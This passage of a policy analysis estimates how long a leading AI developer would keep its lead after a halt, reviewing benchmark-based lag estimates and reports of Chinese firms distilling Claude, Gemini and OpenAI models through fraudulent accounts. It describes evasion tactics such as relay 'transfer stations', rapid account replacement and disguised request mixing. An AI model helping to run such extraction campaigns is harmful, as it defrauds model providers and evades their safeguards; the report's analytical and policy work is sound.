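The top row assumes that research speed is proportional to computing power, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips makes discoveries a tenth as fast. That speed looks too low, given that other developers adopted several of DeepSeek's methods. A relative speed near 1 looks too high, because followers have so far worked on goals that leaders had already shown to be reachable. Lambert and Brand mention a Kimi engineer who said that it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier.

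The last column also looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall gap in computing power has not changed much, which would put past values of $k$ near 1, though it sees reasons for the gap to widen over the next few years. Lambert and Brand think Chinese developers gained a lot of computing power in the first half of 2026 from smuggled chips, data centres abroad and Chinese-made chips. They add that these companies have fewer customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their computing power for training.

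Without the last column, the own rate lies between about 0.3 and 0.9. The lower end falls to 0.2 if computing power accounts for 30% of the leader's progress instead of half, and rises to 0.4 if it accounts for 70%. The upper end barely moves in either case. The range applies to fields with checkable answers and could be lower elsewhere.

Under the equation for a halt, a leader that stops when four months ahead would stay ahead for 6.9 months if the follower's own rate is 0.3, and for 4.2 months if it is 0.9. If the leader instead slowed permanently by 10%, it would lose about a seventh of its lead at a follower rate of 0.3 and eventually all of it at 0.9.

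## Measurements of the lead

In the catch-up equation, a leader that halts stays ahead for at least as long as its original lead. Nobody can observe that lead directly, because tests give scores rather than months and two models rarely score exactly the same.

### From scores to months

The usual method is to take the follower's score and find the date when a leading model first reached it. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, so the follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. Counting back to the higher-scoring model gives a shorter lag than counting back to the lower-scoring one, because the higher-scoring model came out later. Another method is to fit a trend line to each side's best scores and measure the time between the lines. This depends less on release dates, but it hides sudden changes in the rate of progress.

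The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried all of these on Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, using two indexes. One comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines results on tasks meant to reflect real-world use. The other is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which estimates one ability, $C$, for each model from whatever tests it has taken. Each test has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, and the expected score is

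$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, so a given score indicates greater ability on a hard test than on an easy one.

| How the months are counted | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the leading model just above K3 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Back to the leading model just below K3 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Between fitted trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |

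Changing the method more than doubles the measured lead on one index, and the choice of index matters even more. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems included in the Epoch index, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Errors in the scores also make the size of the lead uncertain. K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with Epoch AI's scores for American models, that range puts K3 about three to seven months behind. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since some of the error is likely to affect all models alike.

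All these are look-back figures, but a leader considering a halt needs a forecast of how long a follower would take to reach its present level. scaling01 made one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has an estimated score of 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. That is about twice K3's look-back lag on the same index. Mythos Preview was a large jump, and a look-back figure doesn't include how far the leader has moved beyond the follower's level. The forecast assumes that Chinese developers keep improving at the same speed, which a halt might change.

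Extrapolating a gap can go badly wrong. Dborin's *Prediction* used the look-back gap on the Artificial Analysis index to predict that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026.

### Current estimates

On that day the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale, and counted back to the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

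Almost a third of those 93 days came after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers had been able to use the model since 24 October, and counting to that date gives 53 days. A look-back lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model and then grows by a day every day until it releases a better one, so an average over several months is a safer guide than a single reading.

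Several groups have measured the gap in other ways. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trend lines to the length of task that open and closed models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the Epoch index specialised for cybersecurity to place Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used the institute's own tests of hacking ability to match two Chinese models with closed models that performed similarly.

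| Estimate | Date | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, average since January | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
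| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

AISI's estimated range for the lead was lower than the 6 to 10 months it had found for most of 2025. A later AISI test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found in December that the gap was broadly unchanged. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, and neither model completed the hardest one.

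In the table, followers appear to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, but NIST, the US standards agency, found the reverse for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Cybersecurity scores can also reflect a developer's choices. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so the model's scores may understate what the company can build.

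All the estimates in the table compare open-weight models with closed ones. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the estimates also roughly measure how far China trails the United States. The exception is Ergo, whose longer lag does not measure China's lag.

### Tests that make the gap look small

A follower can train specifically for well-known tests, and questions from public tests can leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?* checked for this by comparing 9 public tests with 8 whose questions were private. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

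The Artificial Analysis index showed a similar shift in October 2026. The company raised the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60%, and the best open-weight model's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12. But Artificial Analysis also added harder coding and science tests at the same time, so secrecy may explain only part of the change.

A follower can be close to the leaders on one measure and far behind on another. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. A week after the model was announced, British and American government testers reported that it did much worse at cyberattacks. Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

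Tests that have topped out also shrink the measured gap. Once the leader scores close to 100%, the test can't show its further progress, and a follower can match its score while remaining well behind in ability. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index in September for this reason, according to its announcement of version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

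These scores don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Two countries with equally good models could therefore do very different amounts of work with them.

Most of these biases make the lead look shorter than it is. The estimates for Chinese and open-weight models range from about three to ten months, and the true national lead is more likely above four months than below.

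### The gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The leading companies are much closer to one another, and first place on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index changed hands at least twice in three weeks. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first with 59. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that by 17 November Anthropic was back in first place with Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had pushed Google into third.

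Some of this movement comes from changes to the tests. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the previous version of the index. Four weeks later, they were seven points apart on the new version.

Other tests also put different models first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. On Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google held the top two places in mid-November, with Meta third and Anthropic fourth. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, put the best Chinese models about 40 points behind the leaders. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 40-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer only about 56% of the time.

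For a company that slows down alone, the relevant lead is the one over its nearest peer. In autumn 2026 that lead was a few weeks at most, and at any moment two of the three companies had no lead. OpenAI passed Carbon's score 20 days after Google had taken first place, so a month's delay could easily have decided which of them was ahead. If a rule or an agreement slowed all the leading American developers together, the relevant lead would be the one over China, which is several months. A company may therefore be right that it cannot spare three months by itself, even if the country as a whole can.

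Long gaps between releases can also make a peer look like a follower. Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a large model. In July, scaling01 placed Google behind the Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index, but by the end of October it was first.

### Released and unreleased models

Outsiders could see Google's recovery only once it had models to release, and it offered Argon and Carbon to selected users first. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, while Artificial Analysis also ranks those with restricted access, so the two can disagree about who leads on a given day.

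The best-documented delay is Anthropic's with Mythos Preview. Its employees had access from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, but limited access to selected partners. Anthropic released Fable 5 more widely on 9 June. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, and the two have nearly the same score on the Epoch index. If the February version was as good as the one announced in April, Anthropic had roughly that level of ability in-house 105 days before the public did.

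A delay of that length would turn a public lead of four months into an internal lead of about seven and a half. Followers also hold models back, though perhaps for less time. If a follower's delay were one month, the gap between the two companies' best internal models would be about six and a half months. scaling01 suggests that more thorough American safety testing could account for about a month of extra lead.

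Outsiders cannot check whether 105 days is typical. The evaluation organisation METR got unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. Such secrecy may protect an internal lead, but it also keeps governments and rivals from knowing how large the lead is.

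### How much ability a month represents

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, a lead of $m$ months means that the leader can handle tasks

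$$2^{m/d}$$

times as long as the follower can. The table compares METR's figure with the slower 5.5-month doubling time in Mozilla's fit for closed models, and with a hypothetical doubling time half as long as METR's.

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.13 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.21 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
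| 1.8 months | 1.47 times | 3.2 times | 10.1 times |

At METR's rate, when the leader can handle tasks that take a person 27 hours, a follower three months behind can handle tasks of about 15 hours, and one six months behind can handle tasks of eight and a half hours. At the hypothetical faster rate, the follower six months behind could handle only tasks of less than three hours.

A lead measured in months can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. If task length doubles every 5.5 months, Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months amounts to a 1.74-fold difference in task length. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same difference builds up in 2.9 months.

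The leader may also speed up more than its followers do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Suppose a leader moved one point a month until three months ago and has moved two points a month since. A follower six points behind is where the leader was three months ago, so its look-back lag is three months. But if the follower still moves one point a month, it needs six months to reach the leader's present level.

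Whether followers are keeping up with this acceleration depends on the measure. In Mozilla's fit, open models double their time horizon every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. But on the Epoch index, scaling01 found in July that Anthropic was improving fastest of any developer, at 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Zhipu AI and 14 for Moonshot.

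## Reports of large-scale copying and what they show about dependence

The length of a lead doesn't show how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. Since February 2026, American developers and government agencies have published figures on how much Chinese companies take from leading American models. These figures are strong evidence that copying is widespread and growing. They are much weaker evidence that the companies depend on it, because they measure how much the companies collected, not how much it improved their models.

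### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers disguised who they were, which broke its terms of service. They mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning.

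Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Followers can therefore start copying a new model almost at once. If they still take months to release an equal model, the delay must come from filtering the data, training on it and working out whatever they can't learn from the outputs.

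In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies of copying and reported much larger numbers. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days in its period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
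| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic gave no counts for the other two, MiniMax and SenseTime. SenseTime had bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude. Those exchanges don't show up as traffic from SenseTime.

Anthropic had already given a different figure for Alibaba. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That period overlaps by five weeks with the one covered by the later figure, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. If the earlier traffic was steady, about 6 million of the 28.8 million exchanges came before May,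 and the total from 22 April to the end of July was about 157 million.

For both counts to be right, Alibaba must have sent at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. That rate is over three times the earlier average, but it is possible because it is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have traced more of the May traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter.

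Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, saving at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and to research new model designs. A follower that lost access would also lose this help, so its own rate of progress would fall along with its copying rate.

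All the campaigns Anthropic found targeted models on general sale. It saw none targeting Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had released only to selected users. This supports the reply's assumption that followers can't distil what a leader withholds, though only as far as Anthropic can detect such campaigns.

### OpenAI, Google and the US agencies

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American developers' work while training R1's successor (Taipei Times, 2026). The News reported in *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* that OpenAI had traced some accounts to DeepSeek employees. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

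Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems spotted the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning traces. It named no company and said that such attempts came from businesses and researchers around the world, so the practice isn't limited to China.

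The strongest claim came on 8 September 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Anthropic was more cautious in February, when it wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on what the companies extract.

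If the agencies mean that most of these companies' progress comes from copying, a halt would give the leader a good deal of time. Under the catch-up equation, a six-month lead would last about 12 months against a follower that gets 80% of its progress from copying. But the agencies infer distillation's core role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and they don't estimate how good the models would have been without it.

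### Teachers that came out after their students

The agencies list twelve models from which DeepSeek took data to train "their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek has released several versions of both, and the table shows which of the twelve models came out early enough to be used in training each version.

| DeepSeek version | Release date | Listed teachers that had come out since the version above |
|---|---|---|
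| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Two Gemini 2.5 previews, "GPT-4 Nano", Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

OpenAI has never released models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The agencies probably mean GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025, though the first could be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024.

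At most three of the twelve teachers could have helped train the original V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous. None of the three writes long reasoning traces. OpenAI suspected at the time that DeepSeek had copied the hidden reasoning of o1, but o1 is not on the agencies' list. Several other teachers came out shortly before the DeepSeek version they might have helped train. Claude Sonnet 4 preceded R1-0528 by six days, and GPT-5 preceded V3.1 by two weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, which doesn't fit the agencies' statement that DeepSeek took the data between late 2024 and mid-2025.

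The list makes more sense as a record of what DeepSeek took for later versions. Most of the skills the agencies name are in legal work, writing, answering questions and coaching, where no program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is hardest to use. Copying those skills would be a real benefit, but DeepSeek could still have developed R1's mathematical reasoning mostly by itself, as its published account of R1-Zero suggests.

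Two other entries have similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so only M2's successors could have benefited. They also say Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and new US restrictions forced Anthropic to disable the model for part of that time. Those weeks left enough time for a last round of fine-tuning but not for training a base model. Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 came too late to help K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle the matter. It mentions one distillation case involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's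 best model.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from American models. That data would not have cost much, since 10 billion tokens cost $100,000 at the illustrative price of $10 per million used earlier. If distillation saved DeepSeek a great deal, the savings came from research it didn't have to do.

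### From exchanges to training text

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert tried to assess the significance of Anthropic's February numbers. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped build, had 20 billion tokens, and he thought making it ten times larger would be quite reasonable. On that basis, the two companies had collected enough to improve their models noticeably. But he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that they came from a small team.

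The number of tokens per exchange matters a lot here, but it can be misleading for agents. Suppose an agent repairs a program in 50 steps, each adding 1,000 new tokens, and every request includes the whole history. The first exchange involves 1,000 tokens and the last 50,000, so the average is about 25,000. But the full record of the task has only 50,000 tokens, or 1,000 per exchange. Counting the repeated history would therefore overstate the amount of useful text about 25-fold.

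Some of the text will also be useless for training, or will have served another purpose. The amount that ends up in a training file is

$$\text{training tokens}=E\times n\times k,$$

where $E$ is the number of exchanges, $n$ the new tokens in each and $k$ the share that the developer keeps. The low case below assumes 1,000 new tokens and keeps a tenth of them. The high case takes the top of Lambert's range and keeps everything.

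| Traffic to Claude | Exchanges | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 15 million tokens | 3.8 billion tokens |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16.4 million | 1.6 billion | 410 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 1.2 billion | 300 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 15 billion | 3.8 trillion |

For comparison, DeepSeek trained its distilled Qwen and Llama models on about 4.3 billion tokens of R1 samples, and trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even in the low case, Alibaba collected over three times as much text as DeepSeek used for the distilled models. In the high case, it collected about a quarter as much as DeepSeek used for V3-Base. Alibaba therefore almost certainly had enough to fine-tune a large model thoroughly. Whether it also had enough to change the base model depends on which assumptions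 are used, since the low and high estimates differ 250-fold.

Lambert's verdict on DeepSeek needs updating because he wrote it before the September report. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek sent 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. His other objections don't depend on the number of exchanges. Training on a strong teacher model's outputs sometimes makes a student model worse, so a developer has to work out how to use them. Copying also can't supply the attempts that the student must generate itself during reinforcement learning, which would total 1 to 2 trillion tokens in the large run considered earlier.

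### What volume can prove

A company that makes an effort to get access to a rival's model and then sends it 151 million requests clearly thinks the replies are worth having. The volume also rules out a few researchers acting on their own. It doesn't show how much the company gained, because additional examples soon add little. In the s1 experiment, a student model trained on 59,000 examples solved one more olympiad-qualifying problem than a student model trained on 1,000.

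Request volume also doesn't match success very well. Alibaba sent Claude over six times as many requests as Moonshot did between May and July, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the stronger open-weight model that summer, and K3.1 Pro held first place in December. Perhaps Moonshot used its data better, or took more from other American companies, whose logs Anthropic can't see. Either way, traffic would be a poor way to rank followers by dependence.

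A low count doesn't prove independence either. It covers only the traffic that one seller detected and traced, and a few thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to start a model reasoning. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want the US government to sanction companies that distil American models, but they call the amount of ability transferred "unclear and disputed". They accept that Chinese developers make real advances of their own, but warn that copying makes those developers look more self-sufficient than they are. They compare this to the American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers in the Cold War. If they are right, a leader needs more than the measured gap to judge how followers would fare after a halt.

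### Chinese documents and replies

Evidence from the Chinese side comes mainly from a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

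The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make the breakthroughs. The reply predicts something similar for followers if the leader stopped. But the documents also show that followers find old models useful. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan published work in which they used GPT-4o, released 21 months earlier, to teach a smaller model to coordinate agents. Keeping the newest model private would not have affected that project.

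A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures. Both have an interest in the answer, since the official's government wants tighter restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

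When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. China's government encourages distillation in manufacturing, although the documents Reuters reviewed don't tell companies to use American models. Alibaba did not comment on the review and had not immediately responded to Anthropic's accusation in June. The Chinese defence has some force, because borrowing goes both ways. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. However, the makers of those models chose to publish them, while the disputed campaigns needed false accounts.

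### Why some developers copy

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026 and concluded that they distil because they lack good data. American developers can buy examples from companies that pay programmers and consultants to write and grade them. China has hardly any such industry, and one team told him that the local suppliers it had tried were a waste of time. Independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax feel the shortage most, whereas Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses.

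Xu therefore expected a cut-off to be a temporary setback, mainly for the independents. A data industry needs little capital and no rare technology, so it should grow once developers are willing to pay. Consistent with this, Lambert had heard by July that Chinese developers were starting to buy data from outside firms.

Xu's division between independent and large companies has held up less well. He wrote before Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba, which turned out to be the largest copier of all, and Xiaomi followed in September. Xu had allowed that large companies might distil too, though they would need it less. Alibaba's traffic doesn't disprove that, since a rich company can afford to collect data it could manage without, but a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation for the copying.

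Lambert offers another reason, which applies to companies of any size. Producing training text takes a lot of computing power. A developer that can't get enough chips can have an American company's chips produce the text instead. Getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and installing them. A former Alibaba engineer made a similar point to Reuters, saying that the result of one expensive query to an American model can be used repeatedly to train a local one.

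The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a halt. If followers copy to fill a gap in their data, they could pay people to write the missing examples and recover within a few months. If they copy to save computing power, they would have to take chips away from other work, which would slow their progress for as long as the shortage lasted.

### The missing measurement

Nobody has published the share of a follower's improvement that came from the leader's outputs, though that figure would settle the argument. A developer could measure it by training the same model with and without those outputs. For example, if a model scored 50 before this training, 70 after training with the outputs and 62 after training without them, the outputs would account for 8 of the 20 points gained, or 40%.

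But a follower that lost access would probably spend the money and staff time on something else instead of just leaving the data out. It might use examples written by people or more reinforcement learning. If that brought the score to 67, losing access would lower the score by only 3 points, or 15% of the gain. If these percentages are treated as shares of monthly progress in the catch-up equation, a leader that halted with a six-month lead would stay ahead for 7.7 months at 40% and 6.5 months at 15%. A study that reported only the 40% would exaggerate what the leader gains by stopping.

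The Chinese developers could run this comparison but have little reason to publish the results. A leader could run a similar one on an open-weight Chinese base model. Anthropic says its own experiments found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent tasks from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores and doesn't compare distillation with other ways of spending the same effort. Observing a follower that has lost access would give more direct evidence. An early hint comes from Zhipu, whose next flagship model is late partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

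## Contract bans and government restrictions on distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, and in 2026 the US government began to support these bans. Some supporters see this as a way to gain time for safety work. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the bill, as saying that every month without Chinese copying is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". He wants to lower the follower's copying rate in the catch-up equation. Whether rules can do that depends on whom they bind, what a court would enforce and how well a seller can hide its most useful outputs.

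### What the terms forbid

The table summarises the business terms the three American companies published in 2025 and the terms on which DeepSeek released R1's weights that January.

| Developer | What it forbids | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products | Models that sort or classify data, if the customer doesn't distribute them; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its service |
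| Anthropic | Using the service to build a competing product, including training a competing model | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google (Gemini API) | Using the service to develop models that compete with it, or trying to extract the underlying model | None stated |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Nothing about training other models | Not needed, as DeepSeek expressly allows distillation |

The American terms don't define exactly what counts as competing. A general-purpose chatbot clearly competes with ChatGPT, while a private model that sorts a company's own documents falls under OpenAI's exception. Much research falls between these two cases. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on Gemini's reasoning traces and released the model for free, and Google's wording leaves unclear whether a free research model competes with Gemini.

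Some open-weight models have more restrictive licences than DeepSeek's. Meta's early Llama licences forbade using the models' outputs to improve other language models. Since releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta has allowed this, provided the new model's name begins with "Llama".

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer publishes or sells conversations with Claude, whoever trains on them may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. SenseTime, for example, bought records of other people's exchanges. Anthropic could close the sellers' accounts, but it would have a weaker contract claim against the buyer.

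### Regional bans and identity checks

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from excluded regions. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models through its API.

These checks fail if the person who opens an account passes it on. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which relay requests from China through accounts elsewhere. Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a seller blocks one route, their software switches to another. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its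 distillation requests with unrelated ones to make the pattern harder to spot. The network replaced banned accounts with new ones within hours.

Sellers have responded by banning whole networks of accounts. OpenAI now bans thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), and its bans rose sharply over the summer. The high number of bans shows that OpenAI is working to stop distillation, but it could mean either that OpenAI is catching more distillers or that more of them are trying.

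### What a developer could claim in court

Breach of contract is the obvious claim against distillers, but courts may not enforce the terms of use. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argued that copyright law largely doesn't protect a model's outputs. A contract that forbids copying unprotected text may conflict with federal copyright law, which leaves such text free for anyone to use. Henderson and Lemley noted that model developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce these terms.

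A copyright claim would be even weaker. In 2025 a US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and a reasoning trace has none. OpenAI's terms also transfer any rights in an output to the customer who requested it.

Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret. Answers that a company sells to millions of people hardly qualify, though a hidden reasoning trace might. Just Security calls the question novel. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, also sees a problem in proving that the rival model got its abilities from the outputs.

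Just Security argues that US computer-misuse law may fit better, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. But most of the people an American prosecutor would charge are in China. A civil judgment would also be hard to enforce unless the distilling company had assets or customers in the United States. In March 2026 Just Security concluded that companies that had extracted frontier capabilities faced "no meaningful legal or commercial consequences".

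### Hiding the reasoning

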